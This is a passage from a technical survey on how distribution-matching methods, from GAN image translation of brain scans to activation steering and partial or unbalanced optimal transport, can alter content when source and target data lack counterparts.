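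These low scores are now mainly of historical interest. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the best methods reach 94.7% on ImageCLEF, 99.5% on Office-31, 93.3% on VisDA and 79.5% on Office-Home. Scores rose because these methods all give less weight to classes that seem to be absent from the target, instead of matching everything. Office-31 has almost no room left for improvement, so it can no longer be used to tell good methods apart, though Office-Home still can.

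### Tumors that appear and disappear

An image translator turns one kind of image into another, such as a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Many translators use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces the translated images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real target images. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. As in domain-adversarial training, the aim is to make two distributions match, but here they are distributions of whole images.

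In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested what this does to brain scans. They translated Flair MRI scans into T1 MRI scans, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They used simulated scans of 1,700 brain slices, half healthy and half with tumors. Each slice had both a Flair and a T1 version, so the correct translation was known. They set aside 300 slices for testing and built training sets from the other 1,400.

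They compared three ways of training a translator:

- CycleGAN learns from unpaired images. It uses a discriminator and a second translator that must recover the original scan.
- A conditional GAN learns from paired images. Its discriminator sees the source scan together with either the real or the translated T1 scan.
- The L1 model also learns from pairs but has no discriminator. It minimizes the absolute difference between each translated pixel and the true one.

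For CycleGAN, half of the source slices always had tumors, while the share of target slices with tumors took 11 values from 0% to 100%. The two paired methods need both versions of each slice, so the share changed in the source and target together. Training all three methods at each share produced 33 models. A small neural network, standing in for a doctor, classified the translated test scans as healthy or not. It was about 80% accurate on the test set.

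With CycleGAN, the share of scans classified as having tumors rose with the share of tumors in the target. It would have stayed constant if the translation had preserved content. A model trained with an all-healthy target removed tumors from scans, and a model trained with an all-tumor target added tumors to healthy brains. The classifier's errors make individual diagnoses unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the trend, since the same classifier judged the same 300 slices each time. The changes are also visible in the images.

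The conditional GAN's diagnoses were more stable, but its pixel error still varied with the share of tumors in training. In some examples, the classifier was correct for all 33 models even though the tumor grew or faded from one model to the next. Counting changed labels therefore misses part of the distortion. Similarly, an edited text could remain a threat but become much milder.

The L1 model was the most consistent. Its only clear failure came when it was trained on scans without tumors and tested on scans with them. When every training scan had a tumor, it still translated healthy brains well. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the model learning from the healthy tissue that scans with tumors also contain.

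### Why cycle consistency did not help

To keep content intact, CycleGAN's training penalizes the difference between a source image a and g(f(a)), where f translates images into the target domain and g translates them back. At first sight, g should be unable to restore a tumor that f removes.

But the safeguard only requires that the original can be recovered, not that the translated image shows the same thing. Suppose each source scan is described by a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tumor wherever x is above 0.5. The target scans are all healthy, with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Let f(x) = x/2 and g(x) = 2x. Then f maps the source exactly onto the target, g maps the target exactly back onto the source, and g(f(x)) = x for every scan, so the match and the cycle are both perfect even though f removes every tumor.

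In a real image, information about the tumor can remain as a faint pattern that the second translator has learned to use. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work on CycleGAN that found such hidden information. Invertible activation edits have the same limit.

The L1 model avoids the problem because it never compares distributions. If it erases a tumor, its error increases at every pixel where the true T1 scan shows that tumor. The prediction that minimizes expected absolute error is the median of each pixel's distribution given the source scan. If a tumor is clearly visible in the Flair scan, that median hardly depends on how many other patients have tumors, as long as the training data includes some. If it includes none, the model has no basis for predicting how tumors look in T1, whichever loss it uses.

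However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the paired models always had the same share of tumors in source and target, while CycleGAN did only at the 50% step. Part of the paired models' advantage comes from having a counterpart for every scan.

### Larger zebras and invented headlights

Cohen and colleagues chose extreme mixtures on purpose and call their example a caricature, but ordinary photo collections can have a milder, unintended imbalance. Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, found one in a standard set of horse and zebra pictures. Horses cover 18% of the pixels in the source images, while zebras cover 37% in the target images. After translation, zebras cover 31% of the output, which is about two thirds of the way from the source's share to the target's.

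Every horse could become a zebra of the same size, so every kind of animal has a counterpart. But the source has too few pictures in which the animal fills the frame. The translator compensates by covering more of each picture with zebra, and in one failure that Park and colleagues show, it put the stripes on the background.

Park and colleagues' method, CUT, tries to preserve content by requiring each small patch of the output to resemble the input patch at the same position more than it resembles other patches of the same input. They use this rule instead of cycle consistency because they consider a one-to-one correspondence between the two domains too strict an assumption. The rule keeps a zebra's head where the horse's head was, but it evidently allows some increase in how much of the image is zebra.

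The usual measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), doesn't penalize such growth and may reward it. It compares summary statistics of the translated images with those of real target images, and lower is better. On horses and zebras, CUT scores 45.5 and CycleGAN scores 77.2. Some of this improvement may come from more realistic stripes and some from larger animals, and FID can't separate the two. Park and colleagues could also check content on street scenes, where each photograph has a matching label map. There CUT improves both the FID, from 76.3 to 56.4, and the share of pixels that a separate network classifies correctly, from 55.9% to 68.8%. A closer match to the target images and better preservation of content can therefore occur together when the two sides show the same scenes.

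Cohen and colleagues warned against using translated images for diagnosis but did not want to discourage their use as extra training data. Recent work on driving shows that invented content can also do harm in training data. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, translate daytime street images into nighttime ones to train a system that detects cars, traffic lights and other objects at night. The translated images keep the labels of the daytime originals, but existing translators often add headlights, taillights or traffic signals to the background, where the labels mark no objects. Li and colleagues explain that the discriminator associates such lights with nighttime style, so adding them makes a translated image harder to distinguish from a real one.

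To measure the damage, they trained detectors on real daytime images and the translated ones, then tested them on real nighttime images. The scores in the table are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. MGUIT is the best earlier translator overall.

| Training images | All classes | Cars | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
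| Day only | 13.75 | 25.21 | 8.28 |
| Day, plus CycleGAN's translations | 13.16 | 26.08 | 4.60 |
| Day, plus CUT's translations | 14.10 | 28.31 | 5.36 |
| Day, plus MGUIT's translations | 15.08 | 27.48 | 6.18 |
| Day, plus Li and colleagues' translations | 17.40 | 30.01 | 8.55 |
| Real night images | 17.86 | 32.59 | 11.93 |

All ten earlier translators in the comparison lower the score for traffic lights to between 3.45 and 6.49, although five of them raise the average over all classes. An average gain can therefore hide negative transfer on one class. Similarly, if researchers report only an edit's average success, good results on complaints could hide negative transfer elsewhere.

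Li and colleagues' translator adds two penalties for features of labeled objects that appear outside the labeled areas. Without either penalty, its score for traffic lights is 5.48, no better than that of earlier methods. The score rises to 7.01 or 7.45 with one penalty and to 8.55 with both. This is good evidence that invented objects cause much of the loss, because removing them raises the score. The experiment provides less evidence about unequal shares because Li and colleagues, unlike Cohen and colleagues with tumors, did not vary how common the lights were in the target. The penalties also depend on labels marking where the real objects are, and matching distributions doesn't use that information about content.

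### From trained networks to fixed maps

The same conflict between matching the target exactly and preserving content applies to activation edits. The partial adaptation results also suggest checking texts that have a counterpart, such as the complaints, as well as the threats, which have none.

The size of the effect in image translation does not carry over to activation edits, because an image translator's generator is a deep network that can change each image differently. The discriminator also keeps learning to detect any remaining differences between translated and target images. By contrast, most activation edits, including the trained ones in LinEAS, are fixed affine maps.

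Suppose that tumor size is a single number, 0 for healthy scans and 1 for scans with tumors, and that half the source scans and 20% of the target scans have tumors. A network that matched the target distribution exactly could erase the tumor completely from 60% of the source scans that have one and leave the rest unchanged. The mean shift instead subtracts 0.3 from every scan, which reduces all tumors to 0.7 and moves all healthy scans to −0.3. A classifier reading the shifted scans would still detect every tumor, unless it needs a value above 0.7, in which case it would miss them all. A fixed shift therefore changes every input slightly, while a flexible network can change some inputs a lot and leave the others as they were.

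More flexible edits are more like the image translators. A balanced plan that sends half the threats to complaints and half to thank-you notes already treats similar texts very differently. Edits based on flow matching, like the one for concise reasoning, learn a nonlinear map and could do the same. Matching the target more closely would then increase the risk seen in the brain scans, unless the fitting data contain the missing counterparts.

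The gains from alignment also apply only partly to activation edits. On VisDA, alignment could improve the classification of photographs because the network had misclassified so many of them beforehand. A language model usually processes its own unedited activations correctly. An edit can therefore recover little content and could lose a lot, so its benefit has to come from the change in behavior.

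## What has been measured in edited language models

Researchers have measured how activation edits change behavior much more carefully than how they change content. The usual measures are a toxicity score, a general test such as MMLU, and perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. If an edit turned a threat into a friendly note about the weather, toxicity would fall and perplexity could stay low, so both scores would look good even though the subject had changed. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that detoxified text stayed close to the original model's lexical diversity, but lexical diversity doesn't measure whether the text kept its subject either.

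### Rival explanations

A missing counterpart is only one reason why an edit might change content. The model may represent two features in overlapping directions, so that moving one also moves the other. The edit may be too strong, or its direction may fit the behavior badly. It may also push activations outside the range that the later layers handle well. These causes should leave different traces:

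| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing counterpart | The change shrinks when researchers add the missing texts to the target set and refit the edit |
| Entangled features | The change persists when every source text has a counterpart, even at low strength |
| Too strong an edit | The change appears only above a certain strength |
| Poorly fitting direction | Refitting on new samples of the same mixture alters the change, or matched pairs of texts disagree about the direction |
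| Activations outside the normal range | Random shifts of the same length cause similar changes |

The causes can also combine. In the running example, the mean shift moves content by 0.4 because the two mixtures differ, and tripling the strength raises this to 1.2.

### AcT in 2024

In their toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues used a classifier to count toxic continuations and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge them separately. Both edits in the table worked best at full strength.

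| Model and edit | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (Llama judge) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, mean shift | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, unedited | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, mean shift | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
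| Llama-3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

On Gemma, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity 7.5-fold as measured by the classifier, but about threefold as measured by the judge. Matching the spread as well as the mean brought no clear benefit on either model.

Missing counterparts probably did not cause the lower MMLU scores. Questions about law or chemistry resemble neither toxic comments nor their replacements, so unfamiliar input seems a more likely cause. The mean shift lowers the score by nearly as much as Linear-AcT does, which also suggests that closer matching is not the main problem.

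Rodríguez and colleagues also used the edits to make a model write about a chosen concept. For each of seven concepts, they generated 500 sentences at each of several strengths and used the Llama judge to check whether the concept was present. With Linear-AcT, the median share of sentences judged to contain it peaked at 87% near full strength. At higher strengths, the concept appeared less often and perplexity rose quickly. With the mean shift, the share peaked at a strength of about 2.5.

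The paper presents the peak near full strength as support for the transport theory, because the edited activations should match the target best there. The peak's location also helps separate two explanations for the damage. If a close match to the wrong mixture caused it, the damage should be greatest near full strength. The decline came at higher strengths, where the edit had overshot the target, so excessive strength is the better explanation.

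Linear-AcT did slightly better than the mean shift on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Linear-AcT raised Gemma's accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% and Llama's from 25.5% to 33.2%. The mean shift raised Gemma's to 25.1% and Llama's to 32.9%.

Only the image experiments directly checked whether the edits preserved content. Linear-AcT raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their measured similarity to the original prompt. However, these experiments used paired prompts. The experiments on toxic text used unpaired data and included no comparable check.

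### Many clusters against one vector

In October 2026, Makarov tested whether clustered transport improves on a mean shift. He had two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, each continue 3,000 toxic prompts.

With the settings in its released code, CHaRS was equivalent to a mean shift at every layer. Makarov set the equivalence margins in advance, at 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity, and the results of all eight tests fell within them. This happens because CHaRS clusters averages of whole comments, which lie close together and far from any single token. A token is therefore about equally far from all four clusters and receives nearly the same shift whichever cluster is closest.

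Makarov clustered single tokens into 32 groups and routed each new token mainly to the nearest groups, so that the map would actually treat tokens differently. At strength 3, this selective map left 39% less toxicity than a mean shift on Gemma and 61% less on Granite. Its output was less fluent at equal strength, with perplexity 17% higher on Granite. But compared with a mean shift strong enough to remove as much toxicity, its perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

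At least part of transport's gain over the mean shift may come from a better single vector, rather than from better destinations for different kinds of toxic text. In a control experiment, Makarov built another map from the same clusters and the same plan, but with routing so broad that every token received almost the same push. This near-constant map also left 14% to 30% less toxicity than the mean shift. Its push was 4% to 10% stronger along the mean shift's direction and also went slightly to one side. The selective map still removed more toxicity than the near-constant one on Granite, but the difference was not significant on Gemma.

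The clusters don't correspond to threats and complaints either. Makarov examined the words in each cluster and found that the clusters grouped tokens mostly by their role in a sentence, not by the topic of the comment. The largest clusters held common words such as "the", while the clusters the plan moved farthest held profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters. At the level of tokens, then, the content without a counterpart may be the swearword itself, which the edit is meant to replace.

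On Gemma, a classifier trained to detect implicit hate did not confirm the selective map's advantage in toxicity scores. Makarov suggests the advantage may come largely from removing profanity and slurs. An edit that does this could lower the toxicity score and still leave a politely worded threat in place.

When Makarov blurred the selective map's plan with a stronger entropy term, the continuations at strength 3 collapsed into repeated fragments. Only 53% of four-word sequences were distinct on Gemma and 63% on Granite, compared with about 90% under the mean shift. Perplexity did not reveal the collapse, because repeated short words are easy to predict. On Gemma, it fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 while the text got worse.

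The running example suggests how this can happen. A fully blurred plan sends both complaints and threats toward the target mean, at (2, 3). Suppose each text follows its own cluster exactly:

| Strength | Complaints go to | Threats go to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 3 | (6, 9) | (−2, 9) |

At strength 1 the two kinds of text become identical, and at higher strengths they swap sides and move apart again. This would happen even if every threat had a polite counterpart, because a blurred plan does not account for which texts belong together. Makarov measured a large sideways push of this kind in the real models and considers it a possible cause of the collapse, but he did not test this by removing the push.

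### Polite text that says something else

Makarov's examples include both good and bad replacements. In one, the prompt is a complaint, with a swearword, about what the holidays can do. The model edited with the selective map continues that they can "be stressful", which keeps the complaint and drops the profanity. In another, the prompt is a crudely worded prediction of some terrible performances. The unedited model repeats the prediction, while the edited one reverses it, writing that "we" are going to have some great performances. The toxicity classifier gave both edited continuations a score of 0.001.

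Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report a similar change in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They trained a neural network to change one attribute of an activation while keeping the rest. Given a prompt about a person who leaked something, the unedited model accuses the person of being a traitor. After the edit, the model writes about a responsibility to the public.

The examples in both papers were chosen to show success at removing toxicity, so we can't tell from them how often content changes. The correct content is also hard to define, because a prompt allows many continuations and there is no particular reason to treat the unedited model's as the right one. Tests on rewriting or summarizing would avoid this problem, because the input text determines what the output should mean.

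Some studies use sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, to compare a continuation with its prompt. Continuations produced with Makarov's selective map were slightly closer to the prompt than those produced with the mean shift when toxicity was matched, but usually farther from it when the edits had equal strength. These scores can reveal a continuation that changes the subject, but they are less suited to detecting a reversal, because phrases such as "great performances" and "terrible performances" are about the same subject.

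### Side effects when counterparts exist

Edits can go wrong even when every text has a counterpart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines mean shifts fitted to 36 sets of binary-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each question has one answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. Some behaviors are still hard to steer, and on some inputs the shift has the opposite of its intended effect.

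A shift is more reliable when the differences between paired activations in the fitting data point in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer are well separated along the average direction. To see why agreement matters, suppose one pair differs by (0, 3) and another by (3, 0). Their average, (1.5, 1.5), is wrong for both, and adding more pairs of the same two kinds would not improve it. The thesis concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple for the behavior. This supports the explanation that shifts fail because the direction fits poorly over the explanation that the behavior has no counterpart in the target.

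In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found unwanted changes despite using paired questions. They applied mean shifts for 11 behaviors, such as a preference for immediate rewards, to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A language model then scored the texts on 15 features, including formality, use of evidence and depth of reasoning. Scores changed significantly in 424 of 495 tests. Texts from the edited models were more ambiguous and contradicted themselves more often.

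Perplexity correlated only weakly with these changes, at most 0.38 for any feature. The judge agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most features, which limits the reliability of its scores. The two answers to a question share a subject but may differ in tone or detail, so the pairing doesn't rule out every difference in content.

Adarsh and colleagues then added a second vector to reverse a particular side effect. They tried this for six features, on texts where the score had moved from one end of the scale to the other. The second vector undid about 78% of the unwanted changes, and the model kept the intended behavior in about 93% of cases. This suggests that the original vector mixed features that researchers can at least partly separate. Such a repair should work less well for behaviors that require vaguer reasoning.

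In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale how steering one behavior affected others, using 67 behaviors and three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

Their controls count against two of the rival explanations:

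- They used only strengths at which the text did not degenerate, and the effects grew almost in proportion to strength. Side effects caused by excessive strength should instead appear suddenly at the upper end.
- Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. Random shifts also take activations away from those that prompts produce, so leaving the normal range is not enough to cause the side effects, provided that the random shifts were of comparable length.

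Simple overlap between directions does not explain the results either. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so no similarity score can predict opposite effects. The best score Ong and colleagues tried explained 23% of the variation.

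They did better by estimating what the later layers do with a push. The predicted effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩,

where vᵢ is the steering vector, W is a matrix that predicts how activations change over the next four or five layers, and rⱼ is a direction that indicates behavior j in those later activations. The angle brackets denote the dot product. They fitted W and rⱼ only on text from the unedited model. Among the effects with the strongest predictions, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

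This is good evidence that side effects follow from how the model processes activations. Unequal content in the fitting sets could still contribute, because the forecast takes the fitted vector vᵢ as given. Most of the variation in side effects followed one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. If the texts that show initiative are also more elaborate than those that don't, a mean shift toward initiative will include elaboration. Researchers could separate this from entanglement inside the model by balancing the fitting sets for elaboration and refitting the vectors.

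### When the fitting sets differ in content

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that the methods it tested steered models away from mentions of minority identities and from African-American English. Both correlate with toxicity labels, so the methods suppressed them along with toxic text. Stronger detoxification made the problem worse. This was an early example of unequal content, since harmless text by or about these groups makes up too small a share of the non-toxic set. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also tested how well detoxified models cover text about different groups and text in different dialects.

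These studies tested methods such as further training on non-toxic text, so they don't establish that activation edits have the same effect. Makarov lists this effect as a risk of his maps but did not measure it.

The closest evidence for activation edits comes from changes of gender. Simai and colleagues used short biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and with the person's gender. Women and men are unevenly distributed over professions such as nurse and surgeon, so the two sets differ in content. They moved activations from female to male and checked whether a classifier trained on unedited activations still recognized the profession:

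| Model | Unedited | Mean shift | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 84.8% | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.4% | 82.3% | 77.1% |

Matching only the mean of the men's activations made a gender classifier predict "male" in more than 99.5% of cases, and so did matching both the mean and the covariance. Adding the covariance therefore barely changed the predicted gender, but it lowered accuracy on profession by four to six points. We would expect this if a closer match to the men's activations also copies part of the men's mixture of professions.

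Estimation error could produce the same result, because a covariance matrix has many more entries than a mean. The classifier's errors would help distinguish the two explanations. If the mixture of professions is responsible, the classifier should tend to mislabel edited biographies with professions more common among the men, whereas estimation error should spread the wrong labels more widely. A more direct test would be to give the women's and men's sets the same mixture of professions, refit both edits and see whether the gap between them closes.

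The toxic and non-toxic prompts in Simai and colleagues' data also differ in topic. They used sentence embeddings to sort the prompts into 20 topics and found that topic alone predicts whether a prompt is toxic with 71.4% accuracy. Half the prompts were toxic, so guessing would give 50%. With this even split, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the topic distributions of the two sets. TV must therefore be at least 2 × 0.714 − 1, or about 0.43.

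If an edit matched the non-toxic activations exactly, and the model identified their topics correctly, at least 43% of the toxic prompts would have to change topic. Some of the measured topic difference may reflect toxicity itself, since the embeddings could group profane prompts together. But the result suggests that ordinary toxicity data can be as unbalanced as the running example, where the minimum was 40%.

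The measured losses were smaller, and missing counterparts are not the only way to explain them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier identified 52.0% of topics correctly before any edit:

| Edit | Toxic activations reclassified as non-toxic | Topics identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 52.0% |
| Mean shift | 79.5% | 47.9% |
| Mean and covariance | 93.7% | 41.7% |
| Activation addition | 99.4% | 40.1% |

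The covariance map lost more topic information than the mean shift, but it also changed toxicity more. Activation addition lost the most, even though it only adds a constant vector and so cannot fit the activations to the target's spread. In these results, the strength of the edit explains the loss of topic information at least as well as how closely the edited activations match the target.

Simai and colleagues also compared edits on generated text, using strengths that kept the continuations about equally similar to their prompts. The map that matches the covariance left less toxicity than the mean shift (0.078 against 0.095). The result for professions therefore doesn't show that closer matching loses more content in general.

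### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

Cohen and colleagues, working with brain scans, varied the target's mixture of content in steps and counted the changes. No published study appears to have done this for edited text. The nearest equivalent uses artificial vectors. Simai and colleagues represented content by three numbers and behavior by one of four classes, then gradually made the class more dependent on one of the content numbers. Every class had the same mixture of content when there was no dependence. Under complete dependence, the classes covered separate ranges of that number, so a vector from one class had no counterpart in another.

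Simai and colleagues tested their edit on artificial vectors, so they could calculate what each one should have become. The average squared error in content rose about nineteenfold, from 0.011 with no dependence to 0.206 with complete dependence, even though a classifier assigned every edited vector to the intended class at every level of dependence. The edit was still much better than leaving the vectors alone, which would have given an error of about 1.5.

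The same experiment on text would need labeled complaints, threats and thank-you notes, and a task such as rewriting, where the input determines the content. It would also need a baseline for accidental changes, because 232 of 1,000 continuations differed when Simai and colleagues ran an unedited model on two types of graphics processor.

In the running example, suppose researchers gradually replace polite complaints in the target with polite threats, until the target has 60% complaints, 20% threats and 20% thank-you notes. The smallest share of texts that an exact match must change falls from 40% to 20%, but the mean shift's push along the content axis grows from 0.4 to 1.2 because the added threats move the target mean further toward the thank-you notes. Adding counterparts should therefore help balanced transport and harm the mean shift. Entangled features alone would not predict these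 opposite trends, nor would excessive strength if the strength setting stayed fixed.

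## Moving only part of the mass

Exact matching forces content to change because the plan must move all the source mass and fill all the target mass. The remedies in this section relax one or both of these constraints when fitting the map. Most come from domain adaptation, where researchers developed them to avoid the negative transfer that full alignment can cause.

### Fixing the amount of mass

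Partial transport moves a chosen amount m and leaves the rest where it is. With source masses aᵢ, target masses bⱼ and costs cᵢⱼ, it minimizes Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ subject to

- πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j,
- Σⱼ πᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢ, so that a source point may keep some of its mass,
- Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ, so that a target point may stay partly empty,
- Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ = m.

At m = 1 this is balanced transport again.

*Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) explains how an ordinary balanced solver can handle the problem. The user adds a dummy point with mass 1 − m to each side. Moving mass between a real point and a dummy has zero cost, but moving it between the dummies has a positive cost, so exactly m moves between real points. Source mass assigned to the target dummy stays where it was, and any part of the target that the source dummy fills receives no real mass.

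The running example's costs per unit are 9 for rude complaints and 25 for threats that go to the polite complaints, and 109 and 45 if they go to the thank-you notes. The cheapest plans are:

| m | Rude complaints | Threats | Total cost | Texts that change content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All become polite complaints | None move | 5.4 | 0% |
| 0.8 | All become polite complaints | Half become polite complaints | 10.4 | 20% |
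| 1 | All become polite complaints | Half become polite complaints, half thank-yous | 19.4 | 40% |

Threats move at m = 0.8 because the polite complaints make up 80% of the target mass and the rude complaints fill only 60%, leaving the remainder for threats.

The earlier bound extends to this case. At most a share min(p(c), q(c)) of the texts can move and keep content c, so a plan that moves a share m must change the content of at least m − Σ_c min(p(c), q(c)) of the texts. The sum is 0.6 here, which gives the 0%, 20% and 40% in the table. At m = 0.6, the identity that links every balanced plan to the mean shift does not apply, and the plan changes no text's content even though the two sets differ by 0.4 in average content.

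The right m is therefore the share of source texts with a counterpart, which the user usually doesn't know. Yang, Tan and Wen (2025), in *Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport*, raise the same objection in domain adaptation, where nobody knows beforehand how closely two domains are related.

Instead of m, the user can choose a reward λ for each unit of mass moved. The plan then minimizes Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ(cᵢⱼ − λ) under the same inequalities, with no fixed total. In the example, any λ between 9 and 25 gives m = 0.6, any λ between 25 and 45 gives m = 0.8, and any larger λ moves all the mass. Yang and colleagues point out that each m has its own λ, so the user still has to choose a value. But λ is easier to interpret, because no mass moves farther than √λ. With λ = 16, for example, no activation moves more than 4 units.

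### Replacing the limit with a penalty

Unbalanced transport has no hard limits on the masses. Let rᵢ be the mass that leaves source point i and sⱼ the mass that reaches target point j. The plan minimizes

Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ + τD(r | a) + τD(s | b),

where D measures how far the actual masses depart from the given ones. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(r | a) = Σᵢ [rᵢ log(rᵢ/aᵢ) − rᵢ + aᵢ],

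which is zero when r = a. The parameter τ sets the price of a departure. As τ grows without limit, the problem becomes balanced transport. Pardini and Papagiannouli (2025), in *Structured Matching via Cost-Regularized Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, give a general definition in which the two sides can have different divergences. An infinite penalty for any departure restores the exact constraint, so a user can also relax only one side.

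The case of one source group with mass a and one target group with mass b shows how τ works. If the cost between them is c, the plan moves an amount √(ab)·exp(−c/(2τ)). The amount falls smoothly as the cost rises, with no sharp cut-off. Solving the running example gives:

| τ | Share of rude complaints that move | Share of threats that move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 2% |
| 20 | 85% | 38% |
| 100 | 97% | 82% |

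The first share is always exp(16/τ) times the second, where 16 is the difference between the costs, 25 and 9, so no value of τ moves all the complaints and none of the threats. Using the sum of absolute differences as the divergence D restores the cut-off. Each unit of mass moved then lowers the penalty by τ on each side, and the problem is the same as the penalty form of partial transport with λ = 2τ.

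Nguyen and colleagues object that τ depends on the scale of the data. If every coordinate in the example doubles, the squared distances quadruple, and τ = 20 has the effect that τ = 5 had before. The share of rude complaints that move falls from 85% to 46%, although the texts are the same. A fixed m gives the same plan at any scale. In activation edits, each layer might need its own τ, because activations at different layers often differ in size.

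### Costly mass is not the same as unmatched mass

Both methods leave out mass with a high transport cost. In the running example, the source mass with the highest cost is the threats, which lack a counterpart, but in other cases it may be mass that has one.

Suppose that a sixth of the rude complaints are not in English and lie at (−5, 0). The source is now 50% English complaints, 10% non-English complaints and 40% threats. If the user cares only about the subject of a complaint, the polite complaints at (0, 3) are the counterpart of both kinds of rude complaint. The squared distance to the polite complaints is 5² + 3² = 34 from the non-English complaints but only 25 from the threats, so the threats move first.

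Knowing the right m doesn't help. At m = 0.6, which is still the share of source texts with a counterpart, the plan moves all the English complaints and a quarter of the threats, but none of the complaints in the other language, which stay rude. Those complaints begin to move only when m exceeds 0.9, after all the threats have moved. Unbalanced transport has the same bias. For any τ, the share of threats that move is exp(9/τ) times the share of foreign-language complaints that move.

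The problem also occurs with images. Fatras, Naganuma and Mitliagkas (2022), in *Optimal Transport Meets Noisy Label Robust Loss and MixUp Regularization*, illustrate it with 12 source points split equally among three classes and 12 target points split 10 and 2 between two classes. Unbalanced transport links fewer points from different classes than balanced transport does, but some wrong links remain. Lowering τ also reduces the total mass that moves, which reduces the benefit of adaptation. Fatras and colleagues therefore accept some wrong links and train the classifier to tolerate them as noisy labels.

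A better cost would address the cause. Pardini and Papagiannouli note that a cost fixed in advance may misrepresent the geometry of the data, and they let the cost vary during fitting. The adaptive transport of Yang and colleagues uses class labels instead. Its cost is

α‖x − y‖² − β·(agreement),

where agreement is the probability that a classifier gives the target example y of belonging to the source example's class. This cost can be negative. The method has no m to choose, because they prove that mass moves only between pairs whose cost is zero or less.

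Suppose a classifier could identify content perfectly in the two-language example. Turning a foreign-language complaint into a polite one would have a cost of 34α − β, while the cost for a threat would be 25α. Any β above 34α would move all the complaints and none of the threats. With squared distance alone, no choice of m, λ or τ could achieve this.

However, the method depends on the classifier, and the user must still choose α and β. Yang and colleagues kept α at 0.01 but set β to 1.8, 5 or 6, depending on the image collection. In one batch from VisDA, a benchmark of renderings and photographs, the target images lacked one class. The plan correctly moved far less mass from this class than from an average one.

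### Outliers that are few and far away

Outlier-robust transport is designed for data with some corrupted points. Yang and colleagues describe it as similar to unbalanced transport. One version limits the divergences instead of penalizing them. The user sets a budget ρ, and the method may replace the source weights a with any weights ã for which D(ã | a) ≤ ρ. It may do the same for the target weights, and it then moves all the reweighted mass.

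This works well if the outliers are few enough for a small budget to remove and far enough away that removing them reduces the transport total more than removing anything else would. Moving a garbled text at (100, 0) to the polite complaints, for example, would add about 10,000 per unit of mass to that total.

In the running example, threats make up 40% of the source. Removing a group that makes up a share w of the source requires a budget of −log(1 − w), which is 0.01 for a group of 1% and 0.51 for the threats. With a budget of 0.01, the method could lower the threats' weight only to about 33%, while a budget of 0.51 would allow it to discard any 40% of the source, including texts with a counterpart. Distance does not identify the threats either, because they lie closer to the polite complaints than the foreign-language complaints do.

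Threats are also a common kind of rude text, not errors in the data, and more of them will appear when the model runs with the edit.

### Which constraint an edit should relax

Wu and colleagues relax the matching in only one direction. Their domain adaptation method limits the target density to 1 + β times the source density at every point of feature space, so β = 0 requires exact matching. With a larger β, some source regions may have few target images or none, but every target image must still lie where there are source images, because the classifier has to label it.

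The transport plan must use all the target mass exactly once, but each source point may receive anywhere from zero to 1 + β times its own mass. In their artificial data, one class made up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, so β had to be at least 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8. With β = 4, all five relaxed methods they tested exceeded 99% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for plain alignment.

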